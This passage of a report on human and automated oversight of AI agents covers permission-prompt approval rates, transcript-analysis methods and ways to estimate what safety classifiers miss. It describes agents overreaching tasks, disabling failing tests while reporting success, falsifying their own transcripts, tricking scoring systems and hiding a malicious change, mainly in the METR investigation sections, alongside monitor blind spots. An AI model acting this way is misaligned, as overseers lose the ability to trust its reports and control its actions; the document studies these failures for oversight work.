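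They blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The company published these totals and the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table is calculated from those figures.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
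| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row is the most relevant to keeping people as a backup for the classifier. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, testers caught 6, or 5% (95% Wilson interval about 2% to 11%). Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but testers would have had to answer every prompt in all 1,053 sessions.

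If the classifier and the testers had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer, which suggests that commands that looked acceptable to the classifier also looked acceptable to people. This is uncertain because Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it used only a handful, most of the 116 misses could come from one or two unusually subtle commands.

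The first row suggests a risk in a different design, in which a person confirms or overrules each of the classifier's blocks. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have stopped, about 85%. If users gave the blocks no more attention than the testers gave these prompts, they would overrule most of the blocks. Users would probably give more attention to a rare prompt with an explicit warning, but the study did not test one.

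Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position.

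Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had performed as well as those who saw the command early, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and still missed more than 870. Anthropic's testers did worse when fresh than the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation, described earlier, who caught one dangerous action in five. Breaks and shorter sessions would therefore do little for approvers like these, who were mostly not examining the commands.

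### How well the comparison holds up

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced a new default. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which makes the counts more credible, but the choice of test also matters. Outside firms also attacked the classifier. On synthetic attacks devised with Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither of the outside evaluations that Anthropic describes measured how well people catch the same attacks, so the human figure comes only from this one experiment.

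With 1,053 testers, chance leaves only a small uncertainty in the human result, a range of about 12% to 16%. A larger concern is that these testers may not resemble people at work. They had no stake in the code, and they may have realized that a destructive command would do no harm in a disposable environment. An engineer whose own database was at risk might well read more carefully, but that engineer is also often in a hurry, has usually approved thousands of earlier requests without incident, and isn't being evaluated.

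The planted commands also favoured the classifier, which recognises danger better than it judges consent. They had nothing to do with what the testers wanted, so testers couldn't use their knowledge of their own instructions. The gap could have been much narrower in a test built from the 52 real overeager actions, where the reviewer often has to judge what the user would have allowed.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a gate that refused every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones but be useless. The omission probably does not change the conclusion here, since the classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.4% in Anthropic's earlier tests. But because of it, we cannot tell from the study whether the testers who refused had recognised the danger or were simply more inclined to refuse.

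These objections could narrow the 75-point gap considerably without closing it. They mostly concern the size of the gap and don't address the classifier's own misses. The software developer Simon Willison observed that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the classifier. If an agent attempted ten such commands and the classifier's errors were independent, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one got through.

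Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't support it, because the participants were answering routine prompts. Nobody has published a comparable catch rate for experts who know the system and have set aside time to check.

### Approval and rejection in daily use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Like the company's previous figure of 93%, this is weak evidence on its own. The tester study makes Anthropic's interpretation plausible because the correct answer was known in that study.

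The company contrasts this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time when Claude Code presents them for approval before starting work. The higher rate need not mean closer scrutiny, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan that contains such a step. If the objections are independent, the user would reject about 39% of 16-step plans while examining each step no more closely than before. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design. So the higher rejection rate doesn't show that users are better at finding harm in plans than in individual actions.

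Users' settings are more direct evidence of what they think of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node.js program, which in practice covers almost everything. About 62% had at some point switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. So for many users, the alternative to auto mode was very little review.

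Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. Their respondents said they were comfortable with limited, low-risk access but drew firmer lines at sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Yet Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The two studies involved different people, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about users' reports of their own vigilance.

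Finally, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, all from accounts that allow the company to analyse their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more, the level of deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

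This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Engineers who work on live systems may prefer manual approval, especially since Anthropic recommends it for them, and their sessions offer more opportunities for severe harm. Manual sessions also keep the broad standing rules that auto mode suspends, so some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. Their harm would then count against manual approval even though no one had approved the actions.

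Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode run for longer and do more. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful, reversing the result. The actual counts could equally make auto mode look even better.

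The grading may also favour auto mode, because a language model that judges harm may overlook the same things as one that blocks it. An action that the classifier allowed because it looked authorised could look authorised to the grader too, which would lower auto mode's figure but not the manual one. Having people grade a random sample from each mode, without knowing which mode each action came from, would have shown whether this happened.

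### An experiment in which most people refused

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a far higher catch rate in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

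One group approved every action. A second group saw only the 10 that a language model had escalated, which included all 7 cases of overreach. A third group first set rules for four categories (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Some figures in the last column of the table are calculated from Yan's counts.

| | Approved every action | Approved what a model escalated | Set their own rules |
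|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | about 52% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach and let 94% of the necessary actions through, so they could distinguish between the two. Several things could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Overreach was not rare, since it made up more than a third of their prompts. There were only 18 prompts, all in plain language. Participants had just answered eight questions about similar actions, and they had no other work to concentrate on. The experiment did not separate these causes, though each is consistent with the older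 research.

Cutting the number of prompts did not improve people's judgement. In the second group, 70% of the prompts were overreach, and people spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, yet they approved slightly more of the overreach than the group that saw everything. This counts against the idea that a good filter will restore attention by itself. However, the prompts used the same neutral description in every group, and explaining why the model had escalated the action might have worked better.

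The third group did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach after adjustment than the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the prompt appeared. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

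The approval rate of 66.8% somewhat exaggerates the effect of setting rules. People who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to the more permissive participants. Yan also added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the one that had let through the most.

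The experiment had a single author, simulated the whole day and put nobody's money at risk. The agent's overreach was also often mild or even helpful. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels. The airport call may not have been a mistake, so people might stop more than 60% of actions that are actually bad.

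### Actions, plans and finished work

An organisation can ask a person to approve an agent's work before it begins, before each action, or when it is finished. In the earlier example of the agent that disables a failing test, the approver would see something different at each point. The plan would have mentioned only fixing the program, because the agent resorted to disabling the test after it had failed to find the fault. The finished work would come with a report that all tests passed. Only a prompt before the action would have shown the user the command itself, but people examine that kind of prompt least.

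Developers seem to concentrate their oversight before and after an agent's work rather than during it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Most did not regularly read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and when they did look at its logs, they skimmed them. They put considerable effort into agreeing on a plan beforehand, because changing a design takes less work than changing code, and they talked most about reviewing the result.

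Planning lets people do more than approve or reject actions. A developer can say which of several designs the company prefers, or break the task into pieces small enough to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents that worked with a person performed better than fully autonomous ones. Unlike catching dangerous commands, this benefit does not depend on a person watching for something rare.

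Some experimental evidence suggests that plans also reduce harm. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. The benefit came mainly from preventing bad situations, and people still had to recognise those that arose. Interviews with participants suggested that intervention depended on whether a risky moment seemed to need a decision, as well as on which controls they had.

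The weakness of a plan is that the agent may not follow it. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and one reported looking at the plan and not caring what happened in between. Checking only the plan is a reasonable way to save time on small tasks with a reliable agent, but it fails when the agent runs into an obstacle and improvises, which is the kind of case oversight is meant to catch.

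Review of finished work has a similar gap. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed every check. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They missed them because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, or found evidence of it and misread it. One person the researchers had interviewed earlier admitted to checking little of an agent's work unless it failed.

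One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because coworkers relied on that developer to know what it did. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Reviewing the result of an agent that has worked alone for a night is a much larger job, and a reviewer who asks for a correction may have to check the whole result again.

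On present evidence, people question plans most, spend the most effort on plans and finished work, and scrutinise individual actions least. How much harm they catch at each point is much less certain. Anthropic measured a catch rate for actions but only a rejection rate for plans, and Dissanayake and colleagues studied defective code rather than dangerous behaviour. Salerno and colleagues cite another experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end, but that preference doesn't show how much harm people catch at either point.

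A direct test would show each person the same harmful step in one of three forms: a command awaiting approval, a line in a plan, or a change in the finished work. It would use engineers' own projects, count how often people refuse safe steps as well as how often they catch harmful ones, and include steps whose harm depends on what the user meant to allow. No one has run this test yet, so the case for having people review plans instead of actions rests mostly on evidence that they review actions poorly.

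## Analysing cases between the alert and the decision

An analyst can read what the agent did before and after an action and look for similar cases, while an approver usually has a few seconds to judge the action itself. The analyst should produce an account of what happened that is reliable enough for someone else to act on. Language models now do much of the reading, and people can share the work with them in several ways.

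### From a batch of flags to a finding

Analysts first group the flags, because one fault can produce many of them. If a bad update causes agents to disable tests in 300 sessions, an analyst can read a few of those sessions closely and then check whether the others match, instead of rediscovering the same problem in each one.

Grouping can also reveal harm that no single case shows. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises conversations with its chatbot, groups similar summaries, and gives each group a title and description for analysts to browse. It helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio showed analysts summaries instead of conversations to protect users' privacy, but this made the summaries harder to check. Some newer systems label individual steps of an agent's work and attach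 a quotation to each label. This suits agents better because sessions on the same subject can involve very different conduct, such as when two agents update a database but only one has permission.

The analyst then reads some of the transcripts beyond the flagged passages to separate mistakes, such as misunderstanding an instruction, from misconduct, such as knowingly breaking a limit or hiding what was done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, describes agents whose instructions allowed only one way of solving a security exercise. The agents discussed this restriction at length while trying to get around it, so they had not simply misunderstood. But the exercises' designers estimated that 30% to 40% were impossible to solve as instructed, and the agents may have taken requests from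 other agents as instructions. The attack was still unacceptable, but these facts affect the remedy. A developer can fix an impossible exercise quickly, while an agent that follows other agents into an attack probably needs different training.

Some cases fit no existing category, and analysts have to name the new kind of failure before anyone can count it or search for it elsewhere. Other cases fit two categories equally well or depend on facts outside the transcript. A second analyst or an adjudicator has to settle these, preferably giving a reason that also applies to similar cases.

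Finally, the analyst writes the finding. The wording matters because the people who act on it may never open the transcript. "The agent concealed a failed test" could lead a manager to withdraw the agent's permissions, while "the agent's report was wrong" might lead only to a change in how agents write reports. A careful finding separates what the transcript records (that the agent disabled the test and reported success), what the analyst infers (concealment), and what nobody has established yet (whether the engineer had allowed the change).

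Some questions take much longer to answer than others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner.

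### Applying a codebook that people wrote

A codebook is a list of categories with definitions and examples, so that different readers can label the same behaviour consistently. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents ACT·ONOMY, a codebook for agent behaviour. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning and executing, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrow categories. A model goes through a transcript turn by turn, picks out quotations that indicate a behaviour, and labels each one at all three levels.

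When a quotation is ambiguous, the model can consult a library of difficult cases that people have already settled. Each entry contains the quotation, the label people chose and a rule for similar cases. One human decision can therefore determine the labels of many later quotations. This uses experts' time efficiently, but it also spreads any error they make to those quotations.

Six researchers spent at least 54 hours in total on the codebook. One spent over 20 hours, another over 10, and the other four at least six each. They started with a model-generated category for each of 565 descriptions of agent behaviour from published papers, then accepted, renamed, replaced or rejected it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that starting with the model's categories may have introduced bias.

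To test how consistently the codebook can be applied, they compared labels using kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, people chose the same broad action for 85.9% of quotations, and the published kappa of 0.81 implies that chance alone would have produced about 24% agreement.

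| Kappa between | Broad action | Sub-action | Narrow category |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (90 quotations) | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| People and each of three models (36 quotations) | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| The three models (523 quotations) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

At the narrowest level of labelling, people agreed on only 30% of the quotations. A count of how often an agent "concluded success from evidence" would therefore depend heavily on who did the labelling, while a count of broad actions would vary much less.

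The models agreed with one another far more than with people on narrow categories. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that a label is correct. The models may share ways of interpreting text that people do not.

Discussing disagreements seems to help labellers agree. In an early round, two of the researchers labelled sentences from papers with a kappa of 0.53 for broad actions. They then spent about an hour and a half identifying unclear definitions and writing rules for borderline cases. On 20 new sentences, their kappa rose to 0.87. The sample is small, and sentences from papers are tidier than transcripts, but the discussion took little time if the rules carry over to thousands of quotations.

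The labels can help an analyst spot patterns to investigate. In one failed coding task, the labels showed that the agent recognised it should test its change, noted that it couldn't, and submitted the change anyway. Gao and colleagues then looked for this pattern in 32 transcripts and found it in 4 of 16 failed tasks and 1 of 16 successful ones. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in three, so the pattern is worth following up but is not yet a reliable sign of failure.

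None of the ten actions in ACT·ONOMY concerns permission. Disabling a test could be labelled as executing, but a person would still have to decide whether the agent was allowed to do it. Gao and colleagues say that using the labels for diagnosis needs further validation, and that the original transcripts should remain the main evidence.

### Letting a model derive the categories

A fixed codebook is least useful when agents do something its writers did not foresee. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTraceGT, a system that addresses this problem by having models derive the categories from the transcripts. It automates grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label concrete incidents, group the labels into categories, and keep revising the categories as they read more.

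In AutoTraceGT, one model describes each incident in two to five words and attaches a short quotation. Another groups the descriptions from a batch of transcripts into categories. A third compares these categories with the existing codebook, adds, merges or splits categories where needed, and records every change. The system stops reading new batches when two in a row have added almost no categories, a point researchers call saturation. A final model writes an overall explanation of how the categories relate.

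Lu and colleagues compared the results with lists of failures that experts had compiled from roughly 500 transcripts for each of three tests: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and WebShop (online shopping). They used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the categories matched.

| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in the human list | 15 | 11 | 10 |
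| Categories the system derived | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Human failure modes that the system covered | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Derived categories that matched the human list | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Experts' explanations of single failures that the system covered | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

On every test, the system recovered at least 70% of the failure modes humans had identified, without having seen their lists. (The recovery percentages are best read as approximate, since they don't correspond to whole numbers of the listed categories; 75% of 15, for example, is 11.25.) But on GAIA, no category in the derived codebook covered the expert's explanation in 42% of individual cases, so an analyst who relied on the codebook would have had no label for what went wrong in those cases.

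About 40% of the categories derived on ALFWorld and GAIA matched nothing on the human lists. Some look useful, such as a GAIA category for agents that announced a change of plan and then never carried it out. The human list had no way to record this because it assigned each failure to either planning or execution. Other categories may be trivial or wrong, and the coverage figures cannot be used to tell which. Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

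The system could miss new kinds of misconduct in two ways. It merges a new category into an existing one whenever the two seem compatible, which keeps the codebook short but may put a new kind of failure under an existing label. An analyst can check these merges in the record of changes, given time to read it. Saturation is also weak evidence about rare events. If one transcript in 1,000 contained a new form of deception, two batches of 50 would have about a 90% chance of containing none, and the system could stop without having read an example.

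Lu and colleagues also used the categories to predict from part of a transcript whether the agent would fail. The derived categories helped on some tasks. But on simulated customer service, they predicted failure less well than categories that a model had produced from a few example transcripts, and this was true for all four models used for labelling. Combining the two sets usually worked better than using the derived categories alone. All of these tests used public benchmarks in which a single agent succeeded or failed at a task. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the system can recognise an agent that completes its task by breaking the rules.

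### Stating what matters before the model reads

With both of these systems, people often see a model's label before they have formed a view of the case. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this leads reviewers to over-rely on the machine and approve its answer. Having people score long answers without any help doesn't solve the problem, because they tire, overlook details and change their standards as they go.

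In Dietz's prototype, the person acts first. The tool is for evaluating written answers to questions, and its basic unit is the nugget, a single piece of information that a good answer should contain or avoid. An expert reads answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote them, then highlights a passage or writes a note. In one example, the expert reads about avocado farming in Mexico and notes a rise in crime caused by the fruit's popularity. A model rewrites the note as a standard question. The expert can edit the question and has to decide whether an answer must, should or should not contain the information.

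Before committing to a nugget, the expert can see which answers the model would match to it, with supporting quotations and a grade from 1 to 5. This lets the expert spot wording so narrow that it matches nothing or so broad that it matches every answer. Once the expert is satisfied, the model checks all the answers. The model may not add criteria, so a person chooses every criterion.

The same approach could work for agents' transcripts, although Dietz did not design it for them. An analyst might read several raw sessions and write a description such as "the agent reported success after removing the check that would have shown failure". A model could then start searching for this behaviour, and the analyst could read the first matches and adjust the wording before running the full search over thousands of sessions.

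The approach would make clear who decided what counts as harm, but the search would still cover only behaviour that somebody had noticed. If the few sessions the analyst read contained no leaked passwords, the list might omit them. Dietz reports no user study, so it is unknown whether experts who use the tool make better judgements, or how much longer they take. Her argument draws on earlier research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

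### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

METR's investigation combined elements of all these approaches and involved far more material than people could read. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had exchanged on a shared board without permission.

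Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading all the transcripts would have taken 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

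People decided what to look for, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and requested more data when the first sets looked incomplete. The model then searched the transcripts twelve times, each time for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. It explained each relevant passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions.

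The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents had selected most of those parts, and the investigators picked others at random. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the main limit became the time people had to read it, rather than machine reading. The investigators did not have time to read much of what several sweeps had found.

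#### Checking the evidence and the analysis

The most valuable check tested whether the transcripts covered all the relevant activity. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them to the transcripts it had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

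OpenAI then supplied a larger set of about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time, the analysis agents traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a particular agent. The larger set also changed the findings, as METR learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. METR could not have found out how much was missing by rereading the original 285 transcripts, however carefully.

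METR also had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. It worked from the moments when an agent had seen a clock, and tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours, but the test over-represented stretches with many known times. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. This check was more independent because it did not rely on the times extracted from the transcripts.

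Checking the agents' interpretations was harder, because a message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR asked an agent to search freely for interesting behaviour, many of its claims were wrong, although it did find some real conflicts between agents.

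The sweeps' results also depended on how METR had defined the behaviour. The original search for deception missed the falsified transcripts. The investigators found examples in follow-up work, wrote a separate sweep for tampering, and eventually identified at least 96 cases. Similarly, a sweep for deleted messages revealed a means of communication that the sweep for communication had missed. Overlapping searches can therefore find things that a single well-aimed search does not, but each additional search requires another pass through all the transcripts.

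METR had the same problem with narrow categories as Gao and colleagues. An analysis agent produced a scheme that sorted the messages into 56 types of activity. When the investigators saw that the classifier could not reliably distinguish attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scoring system, they merged the two categories. The resulting chart was less detailed, but the labels were not precise enough to support the finer distinction.

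### What analysts miss when they rely on summaries

An analyst who reads a model's summary sees only what the summary includes. False claims are easier to catch than omissions or soft wording, because a false claim gives the analyst something specific to check against the evidence.

METR describes an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

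Another reason for caution was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

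One remedy is to link every claim to its source. ACT·ONOMY and AutoTraceGT both attach quotations to their labels, so an analyst can check a label in seconds if the quotation is clear. In the earlier fact-checking experiment, quotations without a verdict were the only display that helped some raters without misleading them. But a quotation can mislead without its context, and following each link back through a long session takes time. Links also don't help an analyst find passages that the model never mentioned. Confidentiality can also limit which quotations are published. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others, and outside readers have to trust those paraphrases.

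A blind second reading can catch omissions as well as false claims. The second reader sees the transcript but not the first reader's conclusion, unlike METR's second analysis agent, which commented on the first one's account. This doubles the reading, and somebody then has to settle the disagreements, which are more frequent when the categories are finer. At the rates that Gao and colleagues measured, two people labelling 100 quotations would disagree about the broad action in about 14 of them and about the narrow category in about 70. An organisation can save work by requiring second readings only for serious cases and asking only broad questions, such as whether the agent exceeded its permission. Using another model as the second reader is cheaper, but the high agreement between models suggests that it would repeat some of the first one's errors.

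Analysts can also read raw transcripts chosen at random, including some for which the model reported nothing of interest. They should write down what they notice before opening the summary, for the same reason that Dietz has experts write their notes first. Comparing their notes with the summaries shows what the summaries tend to leave out, which can lead to a new category or a better search. However, most of these transcripts will be uneventful, and a few of them give little evidence of how often omissions occur. When a session runs to millions of tokens, reading even one complete transcript would take an analyst more than a week. Random passages are a practical substitute, but a passage may leave out the instruction or false report needed to understand an action, so analysts also need the ability and time to search the rest of the session.

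## Estimating what the classifier misses

By reading randomly selected transcripts, reviewers can find what a model's summaries leave out and estimate how much harm a classifier fails to flag. They cannot get that estimate from the flagged cases, however carefully they review them.

Suppose agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, a classifier flags 4,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 300 are harmful. Precision is 7.5%, but the miss rate depends on how many of the 996,000 unreviewed transcripts are harmful. The classifier could have caught anywhere from 0.03% of the harmful transcripts, if all of the unreviewed ones are harmful, to 100%, if none are. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that judgements on the flagged cases alone cannot narrow this range, even with unlimited data. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because human judgements exist only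 for the cases that an earlier step selected for review.

### Reading unflagged transcripts at random

People can estimate what the classifier misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If they read 3,000 and find no harm, the classifier may still have missed some. If a share *h* of the unflagged transcripts were harmful, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless ones would be (1 − *h*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% only when *h* reaches about 0.1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm at about 3/*n* after *n* random cases with no harm.

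Here 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts is about 1,000, so the classifier may have caught as few as 300 of 1,300 harmful transcripts, or 23%. This is the worst case that the sample leaves plausible, not a best guess. Improving on it takes a great deal of reading, at ten minutes per transcript:

| Unflagged transcripts read, none harmful | Most the classifier may have missed | Smallest share it may have caught | Reading time |
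|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 23% | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | about 300 | 50% | about 1,700 hours |
| 90,000 | about 33 | 90% | 15,000 hours |

Finding a single harmful transcript among the 3,000 would raise the best estimate of missed transcripts to 332, which would mean that the classifier had caught only 47% of the harmful transcripts.

Published review volumes are far too small for these estimates. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's classifiers flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, and people read only flagged transcripts, about 50 a week. If people instead read 50 random unflagged transcripts a week and found nothing harmful in a year, the upper limit on the harmful share of unflagged transcripts would be about 0.12%. Anthropic still could not rule out that its classifiers missed about as many harmful transcripts as they flagged in total. OpenAI's October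 design takes a random 5% of what its lightweight classifiers clear and sends it for further review, but a language model does the reading, so the results depend on what that model can recognise.

The method works better when the unflagged set is small. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in the software that prepares AI models to run on particular chips, checked 600 of the records that its initial filter had excluded. People found four relevant bugs among them, which implies about 45 in all the excluded records. The filter had passed 264 relevant records, so it kept about 85% of the relevant total. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from only four bugs. At the 95% upper confidence limit, the filter would have missed roughly 100 bugs and kept a little over 70%.

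These calculations assume that readers recognise harm when they see it. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many transcripts a reader must review without finding a problem to rule out a problem rate of 5%. A perfect reader needs 59, one who catches 80% of problems needs about 75, and one who catches half needs 119. If readers in the earlier example recognised all the harm in flagged transcripts but only half of it in unflagged ones, the classifier could have missed up to 2,000 harmful transcripts and caught only 13%, even though readers found no harm in the 3,000 they checked. Such a difference is plausible because a flag shows readers where to look, and people search less thoroughly when targets are rare.

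### What overlap between classifiers can establish

Running several classifiers gives some information about what they miss, even if no one reads the unflagged cases. Chang and Zhang give an example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 scientific papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If the first two reviewers' finds were independent, all three reviewers would have missed about 30 × 30/6 = 150 acceptable papers. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from how often they recapture marked animals.

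Classifiers usually find the same conspicuous cases, so the true number missed is probably higher than the estimate. The three reviewers found at most 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44%. But the overlap between their findings cannot show that they found many, since all three may fail to recognise some kinds of acceptable paper.

The formula is uninformative for OpenAI's internal monitor, which flagged every interaction that employees had reported, according to IT Brief UK. Because employees found no cases that the monitor had missed, the minimum number missed is zero.

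An organisation with money for more checking can add another classifier or audit a random sample of rejections. In Chang and Zhang's example, a fourth reviewer similar to the first three would find at most 30 more acceptable papers. Having experts read a random 192 of the 800 rejected papers would find about 36 or more, under the same assumption about overlap, and would estimate the total missed to within about 50. The audit takes more expert time, but it is the only option that measures the misses without assumptions about how the reviewers err.

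### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most unflagged transcripts have very low scores, and these make up nearly all of a simple random sample. Harm is usually more common at higher scores. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), people found violations in 1% of the comments that scored below the cut-off, and in 9.5%, 12% and 28% of those in three successively higher score bands above it.

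The 1% figure is the share of *unflagged* comments that broke a rule. It is not the miss rate, which is the share of rule-breaking comments that went unflagged. If the classifiers had flagged 3% of all comments, and one in five of those broke a rule, a 1% violation rate among the remaining comments would mean a miss rate of 62%.

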